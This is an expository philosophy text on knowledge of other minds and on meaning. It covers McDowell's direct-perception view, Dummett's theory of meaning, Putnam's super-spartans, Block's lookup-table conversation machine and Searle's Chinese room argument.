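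The change of subject is important because people, rather than their bodies, groan and are in pain. Wittgenstein asked whether it isn't absurd to say that a body has pain. If a man has hurt his hand, we comfort him rather than the hand, and we look into his face.

McDowell also owed something to P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959). Strawson argued that the concept of a person is basic and that we don't build it from the concepts of a body and a mind. The same Adam who weighs eighty kilos and is lying on the grass is also in pain. He added that nobody could think of pains as her own unless she could also ascribe pains to other people. If Strawson is right, we never had to begin, as Mill supposed, with our own feelings and a world of bodies that might or might not have feelings too.

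A determined sceptic can still ask how the referee knows that Adam is a human being and not a cleverly built automaton. McDowell would answer as he did about Ben, that a perfect automaton might fool the referee but Adam isn't one. Doctors can also go on describing Adam as a body when this is useful. McDowell objects only to treating this as the basic description and then having to reconstruct the person from it. (A later section discusses his wider claim that an "objectifying" view of nature leaves meaning out.)

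Wikforss develops a related argument, which she credits to Hilary Putnam, against comparing other minds with electrons. Rival theories in physics can explain the same instrument readings. But when we explain what people do by mentioning their minds, the facts we want to explain, such as that someone screamed or took her umbrella, already imply that the person has a mind. If we stopped believing in minds, we would lose those facts too, and would have only bodily motions left to explain. So our reason for believing in other minds can't be that they best explain facts we had already observed without that belief.

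Pargetter could reply that we can describe the bodily motions, for example with a camera and a computer, and that minds explain them very well. That may be so, and the argument might justify belief in other minds to somebody who had lost it. But hardly anyone has ever reasoned from such descriptions, so this can't be how the rest of us know that Adam is hurt.

### How much we observe and how much we work out

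When we judge that an injured woman who screams is in pain, we rely on many beliefs about what causes pain and how people show it. This does not prove that we are making an inference, because we also need background beliefs to see that there is a red book on a table, and McDowell accepts that all observation depends on them. Wikforss suggests that he should distinguish common sense from theory in the full sense. Judgements about the book and the woman's pain rest on common sense, which nobody seriously questions, whereas "There are electrons in the apparatus" rests on a scientific theory that people could dispute.

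However, Wikforss thinks that observational judgements are also the ones we fall back on when we disagree. Suppose a woman pours a glass of water and drinks it. One onlooker says she is thirsty and another says she is trying to cure her hiccups. They can still agree that she drank a glass of water, and they would give up their opinions about her thirst long before they gave up that. Wikforss concludes that they observe what the woman does and work out what she feels. She allows for exceptions, such as when someone has just been badly hurt and screams. We would then be as reluctant to doubt that the person is in pain as to doubt that they screamed.

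McDowell could reply that the judgement we fall back on when we disagree isn't always the one we started from. If two people disagree about the colour of the book because the light in the room is odd, they may fall back on agreeing that it *looks* red. If we observed only what we can fall back on, we would only ever observe how things look and would have to work out what colour they are. McDowell has spent much of his career attacking that view of perception, and Wikforss doesn't want it either. She could answer that we rarely have to retreat so far about books but often have to about other people's feelings, which would make the difference between the two cases one of degree.

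Wikforss also thinks that McDowell could accept a common factor without harm. Adam and Ben both *act as if in pain*. This description mentions an action and uses the concept of pain, so it describes more than movement. The referee can therefore see the same thing in both cases without seeing only bodies in motion. His mistake about Ben is to misinterpret a real performance, which is different from seeing an oasis that isn't there.

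This is a good description of Ben, and it shows that a common factor need not be a meaningless movement. But if the referee perceives only that Adam acts as if in pain, he perceives something equally true of Ben, and McDowell's argument against defeasible evidence applies again. Wikforss accepts that we are more fallible about other people's minds than about tables and chairs, and thinks we should expect this because human beings are much more complicated.

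### What McDowell keeps of the inner

McDowell allowed that we observe some mental states more directly than others. He thought we can observe certain emotions themselves, but in the case of pain he preferred to say that we observe the person "giving expression" to it. Nobody can express a pain he doesn't have, so Adam expresses pain and Ben doesn't, however alike they sound.

Ryle would have agreed with much of this. His clown, whose skill the audience sees in his tumbling, could be one of McDowell's examples. But Ryle explained most mental words by what people do and are disposed to do, and McDowell doesn't identify Adam's pain with his groaning or with a disposition to groan. Suppose Adam keeps a straight face so that the manager won't substitute him. Ryle might say that Adam is inclined to groan and is holding it back, whereas McDowell can say that Adam is in pain but isn't showing it,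 so in this case nobody else can see it.

Ryle and McDowell also differ about how much behaviour we need to observe. When a soldier hits the bull's eye and we wonder whether it was luck, Ryle tells us to watch his other shots. McDowell thinks someone who knows the circumstances can sometimes see what is going on in a person's mind from a single act.

McDowell therefore accepts that people have pains, mental images and silent thoughts, and that they can hide these or deceive us about them. He does not object to research on the nerve cells that make them possible. But he denies that there is an *interface*, a surface where behaviour stops and the mind begins, and beyond which other people cannot see.

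The same distinction applies to the pupil who wrote 12 because his friend whispered it. McDowell can say that the pupil's answer looked like an expression of understanding but wasn't one, which Ryle could not easily say. But this doesn't explain why one answer expresses understanding and another only appears to. A representationalist will say that understanding caused the first answer and not the second, and nothing in McDowell's argument shows that this is false.

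### Hearing what someone says

Dummett's dispute with McDowell began over what a theory of meaning should explain. Davidson's theory of what Kurt means by "Es regnet" helps only a reader who already has the concept of rain. Dummett called such a theory *modest*. McDowell (1987) explains in *In defence of modesty* that it gives no account of the concepts that a language's basic words express. Dummett wanted a *full-blooded* theory, which would explain what it is to have those concepts.

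In *Should We Be Modest?*, Özaltun (2022) illustrates Dummett's complaint with the sentence "'Moses' denotes Moses". We can see that this must be true without knowing who or what Moses is, so knowing that it is true isn't enough to understand the name. A theory made up of such sentences doesn't explain what else a speaker needs.

Dummett also thought that modest theories treat language as a code, in which a speaker first has a thought and then puts it into words, and a hearer turns the words back into the thought. He gave the example of a child who can tell square things from others before she can talk. If we say that, when she learns the word "square", she attaches it to a concept she already has, we still have to explain what attaching it consists in, and all we can point to is that she now calls square things "square".

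Dummett wanted to avoid two mistakes, and McDowell agreed that they were mistakes. *Behaviourism*, in this debate, means describing speech from the outside, as sounds that people make in certain circumstances, which leaves out their reasons for saying what they say. *Psychologism* means placing the meaning behind the speech, in the speaker's mind, so that a hearer can only form a hypothesis about it. (Block later used "psychologism" for the different thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Someone could accept Block's thesis and still think that hearers perceive what speakers mean.)

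McDowell argued that Dummett couldn't avoid both behaviourism and the view that meaning lies behind speech. A full-blooded theory has to describe speech without mentioning what anybody says. If that description covers everything a hearer perceives, the meaning has to be either a pattern in the sounds, as behaviourists think, or something behind them. In *Use and Meaning*, Heck calls this picture of the hearer the "sense-datum conception of understanding". It resembles the old theory that we never see lamps and desks, but only have visual impressions from which we infer that they are there.

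McDowell thinks that hearers perceive what people say. When a station announcer says that the 10.15 to Leeds is cancelled, a passenger who speaks English hears that her train is cancelled. A minute later, she may well have forgotten the exact words. A tourist beside her who knows no English hears only a voice. McDowell (1981) argues in *Anti-realism and the epistemology of understanding* that it would "falsify the phenomenology of understanding speech in a familiar language" to say that the passenger perceives what the tourist perceives and then interprets it. If what she hears already has a meaning, we can describe her evidence without behaviourism and need not look for the meaning behind it.

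McDowell recognised that a listener who seems to hear meaning directly in speech might still be relying on a theory. A trained physicist may seem to see particles moving in an apparatus, but she would have to defend a theory if challenged. McDowell thinks speech is different because of how we learn it. Someone learning physics already knows a good deal about the world and adds a theory to that knowledge. A child learning her first language is only beginning to give and understand reasons, so she can't be adding a theory of other people's noises to an existing view of the world. McDowell later called abilities of this kind, which upbringing makes natural to us, *second nature*.

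Wikforss doubts that we observe what people say. If we can't make sense of a remark, we usually first question whether we have understood it. We decide that the speaker made a slip of the tongue or used a word in an unusual way, and still believe that she uttered the words. This is true of difficult remarks, but the passenger at the station would probably be surer that her train was cancelled than of any particular word in the announcement.

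Dummett had another reason for tying meaning closely to use. He imagined Martians who speak a language that sounds just like English. They use every sentence as we do, and would in any situation, yet they mean something different by some of those sentences. We could talk to them for years without finding out. Dummett concluded that if people could use sentences identically and still mean different things, we would need faith to believe that we understand our neighbours. McDowell could treat the Martians as he treated Ben. Even if the Martians could fool us, it wouldn't follow that our neighbours never give us more than the Martians would.

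### Whether hearing the meaning explains it

Dummett accepted that we hear people as saying things and not just as making noises. Heck thinks he could accept this without harming his position, because he was asking what makes a sentence mean what it does, while McDowell's point is about how hearers know what it means. The helium example drew the same distinction between what makes something so and how we know that it is. Dummett had a good reason to leave meanings out of his description of how people use sentences. It explains nothing to say that "Snow is white" means that snow is white because we use it to say that snow is white.

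McDowell suggested that once we stop thinking of speech as noise, no serious question remains about what makes words mean what they do. Heck replies that if a man asks "Why am I here?", it doesn't help to tell him that "here" refers to the place where the speaker is. He already knows that, and wants to know what brought him to this particular place. Likewise, someone may ask why "snow is white" means anything at all, when "blurg is white" means nothing, and why "snow is white" isn't about the colour of grass.

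McDowell has an answer to this, though Heck considers it thin. On his account, a sentence means that snow is white if taking it that way helps make the speakers' behaviour as a whole "sufficiently intelligible", given their attitudes and the facts around them. This is close to Davidson's view. But we don't check whether an interpretation makes a stranger intelligible overall before we understand him, so McDowell can't reject Dummett's account merely because hearers don't reason in the way it describes.

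McDowell's more serious objection is that people speak for reasons, and that we lose sight of this as soon as we describe their speech without mentioning what they say. Heck, in *Reason and Language*, adapts an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. A professor writes a letter of recommendation saying only that Mr Jones is punctual and has excellent penmanship. His readers conclude that he doesn't think much of Jones as a student. They reach this conclusion by asking why he said this and nothing more. That question makes sense only if he said it on purpose, which is why nobody asks it about a cough. Heck agrees that Dummett never found a satisfactory way to allow for this. But McDowell's claim that only a modest theory can allow for it rests largely on the question of how else it could be done, and Heck tries to answer that question.

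Dummett at one time treated speaking a language as a practical ability, like a fish's ability to swim, that doesn't require thought. Heck and McDowell both reject this because a person can't use a sentence to say that snow is white unless she can think that snow is white. Heck argues, however, that we can refer to speakers' minds without mentioning what their words mean. Following Grice, we might say that Kurt means that it is raining if he makes certain sounds intending his listener to believe that Kurt believes it is raining, and to believe this by recognising his intention. This explains the meaning of words by the content of thoughts, but doesn't explain the content of thoughts.

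Heck's other proposal suits Dummett better, because Dummett did not want to explain words by thoughts that speakers already have. It could explain sentences about the past through what speakers mean by the matching present-tense sentences, and through how accepting a sentence changes what they believe. It would not have to assume that speakers could think about the past before they learnt to talk about it. Heck doubts whether this would work for the most basic sentences, where there is nothing simpler to rely on.

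Özaltun argues that neither Dummett nor McDowell would accept the compromise. A cyclist needn't know exactly how she moves her arms to keep her balance, and we can describe the movements without mentioning her mind. Choosing words is different, because even a person who is lying or joking has to know what her words mean. Crediting speakers with that knowledge assumes much of the understanding that Dummett wanted to explain. Özaltun thinks McDowell has shifted the burden of proof to Dummett's supporters, who now have to produce at least one description of speech that leaves meaning out and still shows why speaking is rational.

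Philosophers who think they can explain what makes people's words mean what they do haven't produced an explanation, but that doesn't prove that they can't. If they did, a passenger at a station would still hear that her train was cancelled. So McDowell could be right about how we know what people mean, even if he was wrong to think that nobody can explain what makes their words mean it.

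## Cases in which behaviour and understanding seem to come apart

A pupil who repeats answers whispered by a friend will eventually give himself away, because the friend can't follow him everywhere, so behaviourists can reply that we should watch him for longer. Hilary Putnam, Ned Block and John Searle each imagined a case in which watching for longer would never help. Putnam described people who are in pain but never show it, Block described a machine that talks sensibly but has no intelligence, and Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

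### People who never show pain

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, began with an imagined community of "super-spartans". The adults feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they think it important not to show it, and have trained for years not to wince, scream, sweat or grit their teeth. They will admit to being in pain, but only in a pleasant, level voice.

A behaviourist can still point out that the adults talk about their pains and that their children cry. To remove this evidence, Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the spartan code. He then supposed that the whole community stops mentioning pain and pretends not to know the word. One of these "super-super-spartans" may act as if nothing were wrong while thinking that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his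 family.

Somebody who has never felt pain and doesn't know what it is would say and do the same things as him, without feeling the pain he feels. If the story makes sense, pain can't consist in behaviour. Putnam concluded that we can't infer from "X has a pain" alone what X will do, or even what X will probably do. We also need to know what X believes and wants, as we did with Ruth and her umbrella.

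Putnam thought that "pain" works like the name of a disease. Doctors knew polio by its symptoms before anyone found the virus. Once they could test for the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The word had always meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms, so its meaning hadn't changed. Similarly, pain is the feeling that normally makes people wince, and it can occur without its usual effects.

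### Whether such people could have learnt what pain is

A follower of Wittgenstein will ask where the super-super-spartan got his concept of pain. We learn the word as small children, when we cry and adults see that we are hurt and teach us what to say. If nobody ever winced or cried, adults could not teach the word. Supposing that the children know the language from birth seems only to avoid the difficulty.

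Putnam replied that this confuses what has to be true for people to talk about pain as we do with what has to be true for pain to exist. Perhaps nobody can use the word as we do without having winced at some time, but it doesn't follow that nobody can be in pain unless somebody has winced.

This seems right. Newborn babies feel pain without having the concept, and we can apply our own concept, which we learnt from people who wince, to people who don't. A man who hides his pain to protect his family's honour does need the concept, since he must know what he is hiding, but he could have inherited it from ancestors who winced. At most, the objection shows that a species in which nobody had *ever* shown pain would not have our word for it.

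The same objection would be stronger against a parallel story about understanding. Suppose that everyone in a community understands arithmetic, although nobody there has ever counted, added or corrected a mistake. If Wittgenstein was right, 1002 is the correct number to write after 1000 when adding 2 partly because of how people continue such series and correct each other. Without these practices, it is hard to say what the people in this community understand.

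Behaviourists also complained that nobody could find out whether the super-super-spartans were in pain. Putnam agreed that watching them wouldn't tell us, but thought that examining their brains could. Suppose that scientists discover waves coming from human brains, and a simple way of decoding them into English sentences that match what people are thinking. If the same method turns the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent complaints about pain, chance can't plausibly explain the result. Astronomers reason in the same way about the helium in the sun. Putnam added that further discoveries could overturn the conclusion that the super-super-spartans are in pain, for example if a second kind of wave decoded into sentences in which they gloated about fooling the visitors with the first kind.

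### What the silent sufferers show about understanding

Ryle could say that fear of disgrace masks the man's inclination to scream, just as packing masks the fragility of the glass. This fits the story well, but it uses a fear to explain why he doesn't scream. That is a problem for anyone who wants to define pain by behaviour alone, though not for Ryle. Hempel could answer differently, because he counted events in the nervous system among his tests for toothache. But a philosopher who relies on those tests is no longer saying that pain is a matter of outward behaviour.

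The case is less of a problem for the other views. Functionalists can say that the pain still has most of its usual role, because it produces the wish to scream and the effort not to. McDowell can treat the man like the footballer Adam keeping a straight face. The case is harder for interpretationists, because the man's public behaviour makes just as much sense if he feels nothing. Schwitzgebel's version handles it best, because it counts how things feel to a person as well as what the person does.

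The case supports the view that we have a conscious inner life, but not that science could never reach it. Understanding may not be inner in this sense. As Putnam remarked, nobody can have a severe pain without knowing it, and if a person can't tell his situation from being in pain, then he is in pain. But a person can be wrong about whether he understands. Wittgenstein's pupil can feel quite sure that he understands how to keep adding 2, and then write 1004 after 1000. So someone could agree that pain is more than behaviour and still think that understanding is just behaviour.

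### A machine that looks up its replies

The super-super-spartans show that a person can have a mental state without the behaviour, and somebody who pretended perfectly to be in pain would show the reverse. Block pointed out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this second sort of case is hard to construct for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, not being brighter than other people. Anything that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to need intelligence to do it. A behaviourist could therefore concede that the right behaviour is not enough for pain and still insist that it is enough for intelligence.

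Block wanted to refute the best version of this claim, so he first improved it. If being intelligent means convincing a judge, whether a machine counts as intelligent depends too much on the judge. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A more suspicious judge might make the opposite mistake and fail an intelligent machine because its style was odd.

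Block therefore dropped the judge and required only that the replies be sensible. He allowed, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists could define "sensible" without mentioning minds. He also replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, since a paralysed person, or one who finds it useful to act stupid, may have the capacity and never use it. He called the result the *neo-Turing Test conception* of intelligence:

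Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal stimuli.

His machine has this capacity and works as follows:

1. The programmers consider every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. There is a vast number of these, but not an infinite number.
2. They record the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always says something sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.
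3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

The machine gives a sensible answer to whatever the interrogator says. Yet Block thought that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and most people who look at the four steps will agree. He concluded that *psychologism* is true, meaning that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not because of how they process information.

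Block keeps every actual and possible conversation the same and varies the mechanism that produces them. The mechanism is "inner" in the sense that a clock's wheels are. It is not private, since anyone who opened the machine could find out that it is only searching a list.

Block accepted that a mind could work differently from ours. He imagined that we trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films for years before psychologists discover that their minds work on quite different principles. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to decide then that the Martians had never been intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing is not good enough for intelligence.

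### How large the list would be

A hundred words take less than a minute to say. If the speakers have a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 possibilities for each of the hundred places, so the number of strings is:

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so writing out all the strings, one per atom, would take 10³²⁰ universes. Block suggested saving space by holding the conversation in Basic English, which has 850 words, but that only reduces the number of strings to about 10²⁹³.

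Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. Block's own estimate counts only strings that make sense, but covers a whole hour of conversation. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences in English. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings.

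A branching tree would be smaller, because the programmers need only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If she contributes fifty of the hundred sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ possibilities, the tree has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches. It would have more branches than there are atoms in the observable universe by her sixth remark.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

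If somebody says that being a bachelor consists in living alone, we can refute him by imagining a bachelor with a flatmate, without having to find one. Block thought his machine refuted behaviourism in the same way, because behaviourists presented their view as an account of what intelligence *is*, and such an account must be right about possible cases as well as actual ones. He did suggest that if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

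A behaviourist could reply that he is offering a law of psychology, which needs to hold only in a world like ours. Block answered that if the machine breaks any laws, they are laws of physics. Human beings with exactly our psychology could live in a world whose physics allowed such a machine, and the supposed law would be false there. Block also saw no sign that the definition had ever helped a psychologist discover anything.

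This seems a good defence as far as the constitution of intelligence goes. The size of the list matters a great deal, however, to how we tell whether something is intelligent. Since no such list could keep up a conversation for an hour, anything that does keep one up must be producing its answers in some more economical way. The arithmetic suggests that Descartes was right about machines that need a separate arrangement for each occasion, though it has no bearing on machines that work things out. (A later section discusses whether language models are lookup tables.)

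In 1978, replying to an early version of the paper, Dennett proposed amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without the explosive growth that the list suffers from. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside the system. He also found it unclear whether a system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it until the conversation is over. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If the system must avoid it altogether, human beings may fail, since our own methods might also become unmanageable if the task were long enough.

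Dennett can accept the first of these points without giving up much. He can still say that people with different brains may share a belief, as long as none of those brains works by looking up responses in a list. But he can't say that the pattern in a thing's behaviour is enough to settle whether it has a mind.

### Whose intelligence it is

Another reply is that the conversation does show intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to the programmers. If a letter makes us laugh, we credit the writer with a sense of humour, not the paper. On this view, the machine is not a case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence, because somebody intelligent thought of every line.

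Block agreed that the machine's intelligence came from its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one programmer can tell another that their colleague Jones thought of it. But if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he thought its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed. He pointed out that the behaviourist can't draw this distinction, because the neo-Turing Test conception defines intelligence only by inputs and outputs. He compared the first machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we stop admiring him when we learn how he does it.

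The behaviourist might add the machine's history to the definition, so that it depends on who composed the replies rather than how the machine finds them. Block thought this was the wrong criterion. If a cosmic accident had produced the same machine with the same tapes, nobody would have composed the replies, but the machine would still only be searching a list.

Davidson would also deny that the accidental machine means anything, but only because it has no past dealings with the world. Its design would not matter to him. So a person can agree that Block's machine understands nothing and still reject psychologism. The machine supports psychologism only if we judge that it understands nothing *because* it merely searches a list, and the four steps are so simple that this judgement is very natural.

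### Conversations without a time limit

Unlike a person, Block's machine runs out of tape after an hour. If nobody told the programmers in advance how long the test would last, they could not prepare for it, and the machine's behaviour would eventually differ from ours.

Block answered that people can't keep a conversation going for ever either. Few of us could last ninety years and none of us five hundred, so the programmers need only prepare for as long as a person could continue. The critic may say that we *would* go on for ever if it weren't for boredom, forgetting and death, much as Chomsky says that we could understand sentences of any length if our memories were unlimited. Block was happy to agree, but to say this, the critic has to separate our ability to use language from our memory, motives and emotions, and imagine changing some of these while leaving the others alone. The critic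 is then already talking about inner mechanisms. If the critic imagines only that we don't die, we might be unable to erase old memories, and would then stop making sense once our brains were full.

The critic has still noticed a real difference. A person can continue a conversation for longer if we give her more time, whereas somebody would have to write the machine a new list. Similarly, a pupil who has learnt to add two can continue past any number his teacher thought of. But this is a difference in how the person and the machine produce their answers, so it supports Block more than the behaviourist.

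Representationalists can accept all of this. They say the machine lacks parts it can reuse in new combinations, since each conversation is stored whole on the tape, like an entry in a phrase book. McDowell can say that the machine's printed sentences only appear to be remarks. But to explain why Aunt Bertha's sentences are real remarks and the machine's aren't, he will probably have to mention how each came about.

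### The man in the Chinese room

Block thought that his machine's processing lacked a certain richness, and that a machine with richer processing might well be intelligent. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program, however rich, is enough for understanding. He was attacking a view he called *strong AI*, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things.

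John Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it stored general information about what happens in restaurants.

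Searle imagined himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but a book of rules in English tells him which characters to hand out in return for which others, and he can follow it by looking at their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands back answers. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands only the English.

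The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Block varied the processing, but Searle keeps both the processing and the answers the same and asks whether anyone who carries out the processing knows what the symbols mean. The inner state at issue here is one with content, meaning that it is about something. When Searle reads the English word "hamburger", he thinks about hamburgers, but when he copies the Chinese word for hamburger, he thinks about a squiggle. His argument is therefore aimed at people like Fodor, who explain thinking as a process that responds to the shapes of symbols.

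Searle's Chinese room is less of a threat to Ryle. If somebody pushed a note under the door saying in Chinese that the building was on fire, the man would follow his rules and pass back an alarmed reply, but he wouldn't leave. He wouldn't laugh at jokes in Chinese or notice a mistake in a story. Ryle thought that understanding shows itself in indefinitely many ways, and the man displays only one of them. A behaviourist can therefore agree, based on what the man does and fails to do, that he doesn't understand Chinese.

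### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and his working notes. The system as a whole may understand Chinese although the man does not, just as a person can understand English although none of her brain cells does.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him and he would still understand no Chinese, so the system couldn't understand any either. Searle also found it hard to believe that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with some bits of paper could produce something that does.

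The rejoinder is weaker than it looks. Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains may solve complicated equations when we run to catch a ball, though most of us couldn't solve them on paper. So a process inside a person can have an ability that the person lacks. David Cole asked what would happen if the people outside asked personal questions. In English, Searle will say how tall he is and what he had for breakfast. In Chinese, the program produces the answers, and they may describe someone of a different height who ate a different breakfast and grew up in Beijing. If anybody understands the Chinese, it isn't Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is no more relevant than one twin's ignorance of what the other is thinking. An interpretationist would find this natural, since the two sets of answers make most sense if we ascribe them to two different people.

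Searle rejected the idea of a second understander. He argued that the part of him that deals with English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that deals with Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese part with more was that its answers are good. But he and his opponents disagree about whether good answers from the right program are enough. He accused them of begging the question, and they can fairly say the same of him, because he needs to show that nothing would understand Chinese and has shown only that he would not.

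### The robot reply

Most of us know what hamburgers are because we have seen and eaten them. So perhaps the computer needs a body. If we put it inside a robot with a camera, and with arms and legs that its program controls, it could connect the Chinese word for hamburger with hamburgers.

Searle first remarked that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up strong AI, because they admit that running a program is not enough for understanding. Then he imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but nobody has told him so. He follows the rules as before, without understanding the symbols or knowing what the robot sees or where it is walking.

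Fodor agreed with Searle that a program is not enough for beliefs, but thought Searle was wrong about the robot. In Fodor's view, a symbol gets its meaning from the right kind of causal connection with things in the world. A connection that runs through a little man with a rule book is probably not the right kind, but another connection might be. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

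Davidson's objection to typed answers puts him close to the robot reply. On his view, Searle is right that the room understands nothing, but more because it lacks contact with the world than because of its program. As with the systems reply, the ignorance of the man inside the robot may be irrelevant. If the robot destroyed part of a city, nobody would blame the man, who was only copying symbols he didn't understand. What he knows doesn't seem to determine what the robot did, and it may not determine what the robot understands.

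### Searle's own view

Searle agreed that machines can think, because he considered our brains to be machines that think. He also allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might understand things. But he held that understanding depends on the *causal powers* of the brain, as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of plants. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and Searle saw no reason to expect a computer that simulates understanding to actually understand.

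Searle applied his Chinese room argument even to a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the man in the room opening and shutting valves in an enormous set of water pipes, arranged to match those cells. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because in his view the pipes would reproduce the brain's pattern but not its ability to produce understanding.

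Searle never says which causal powers let brains understand. We know that brains have them because we have brains and we understand things. But if we could walk inside an enlarged brain, as Leibniz imagined walking inside a thinking machine the size of a mill, we would see only parts acting on other parts. This wouldn't look any more like understanding than the water pipes in Searle's thought experiment do. So the fact that we can't see how pipes could understand is poor evidence that they couldn't.

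Searle also distinguished *original* intentionality, which a thing has in its own right, from meaning that it borrows from someone else. He thought that a computer's output, like the numeral on the teacher's board, has only borrowed meaning. In his later work he tied original intentionality to consciousness, and by 2010 he was saying that the Chinese room shows that a program isn't sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality".

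The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument doesn't directly support the claim that understanding requires consciousness. Someone could accept the argument and still think that a system might understand a language without being conscious, or be conscious in the way a dog is without understanding a language. If understanding does require consciousness, it is also hard to explain how natural selection could have favoured creatures that understand. If unconscious creatures could talk and act exactly as we do, they would have survived and reproduced just as well.

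Searle had a stronger reply when critics asked how he knew that *other people* understand Chinese, if behaviour is not enough. He said he was asking what he ascribes to people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do. He accepted that we would be right to ascribe thoughts to a robot that behaved just like a human, as long as we didn't know how it worked. Like Block, he thought that learning how it worked could be a reason to change our minds.

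### Which inner difference matters

The three cases give some support to the idea that two beings can behave alike but have different minds. Putnam's case is convincing about pain, and Block's is convincing about intelligence, provided that a machine that could never be built can refute a definition. Searle's is the weakest because it assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing in the room does.

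These cases don't support a single account of the inner difference, because each philosopher names a different thing. Putnam's silent sufferer has a feeling. Block's machine lacks richness of processing, though Block admitted that he wished he could say more about what that richness is. Searle's room lacks the causal powers of a brain. These answers can also conflict. Block said in a footnote that some systems in which a little man shuffles symbols are intelligent, as long as the causes and effects among their states mirror those among ours, whereas Searle would say that no such arrangement is enough.

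Block also doubted that all unintelligent conversationalists would share the same defect. He imagined a robot that looks and acts like you, with a tiny person inside it who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person works out from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it. Block suspected that this robot had no thoughts either, even though it doesn't work by searching a list. But he warned that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. William Lycan had pointed out to him that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain, you might find it just as absurd that the molecules bouncing around you had anything to do with somebody's experience.

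Suppose the pupil who wrote 10, 12, 14 turns out to be reading his answers off a stored list. Block's machine gives us a reason to say that he doesn't understand the series after all. But when someone asked Block what he would say if all human beings turned out to work like his machine, he replied that he wasn't very sure. He might have to admit that the machine was intelligent, much as an atheist who turned out to be God would have to admit that God exists.

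## Whether natural science can find a mind in bodily movement

A woman at an auction raises her right arm, and the auctioneer takes it as a bid of £500. A physicist with good enough instruments could record the height of her hand at every moment, how fast it rose and the force in each muscle. Nothing in these measurements would mention a bid. This suggests an argument against anyone who thinks, as McDowell does, that we can see meaning in what other people do:

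1. Natural scientists describe a movement in physical terms, such as position, speed and force.
2. A movement described only in these terms doesn't mean anything.
3. The physical description leaves out nothing that is really in the movement.
4. So the movement itself means nothing. If the woman meant something by it, her meaning lies behind the movement, and if it isn't there either, it is nowhere.

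### The objectifying view

At the end of "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge", McDowell argued that people find this way of thinking so natural because they take what he called an *objectifying* view of reality, in which nothing that happens has a meaning in itself. On this view, human behaviour is no more expressive than that of the planets. Since we still believe that people have minds, we suppose that the mind "retreats behind the surface", and then wonder how anyone else could know about it.

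McDowell acknowledged a debt here to the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. In the opening chapter of *Hegel* (1975), Taylor described how people before the scientific revolution saw the world as expressing an order of ideas. One of Galileo's critics argued that Jupiter could not have moons, because there had to be seven planets (counting the sun and moon) to match the seven openings in the human head. Astronomers made progress by giving up this kind of reasoning.

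McDowell objected to treating a method that suits astronomy as a guide to everything that exists, though he did not want to bring back the idea that the movements of planets have meaning. If we choose to describe a person's movement without mentioning what they mean by it, our description is not evidence that they meant nothing.

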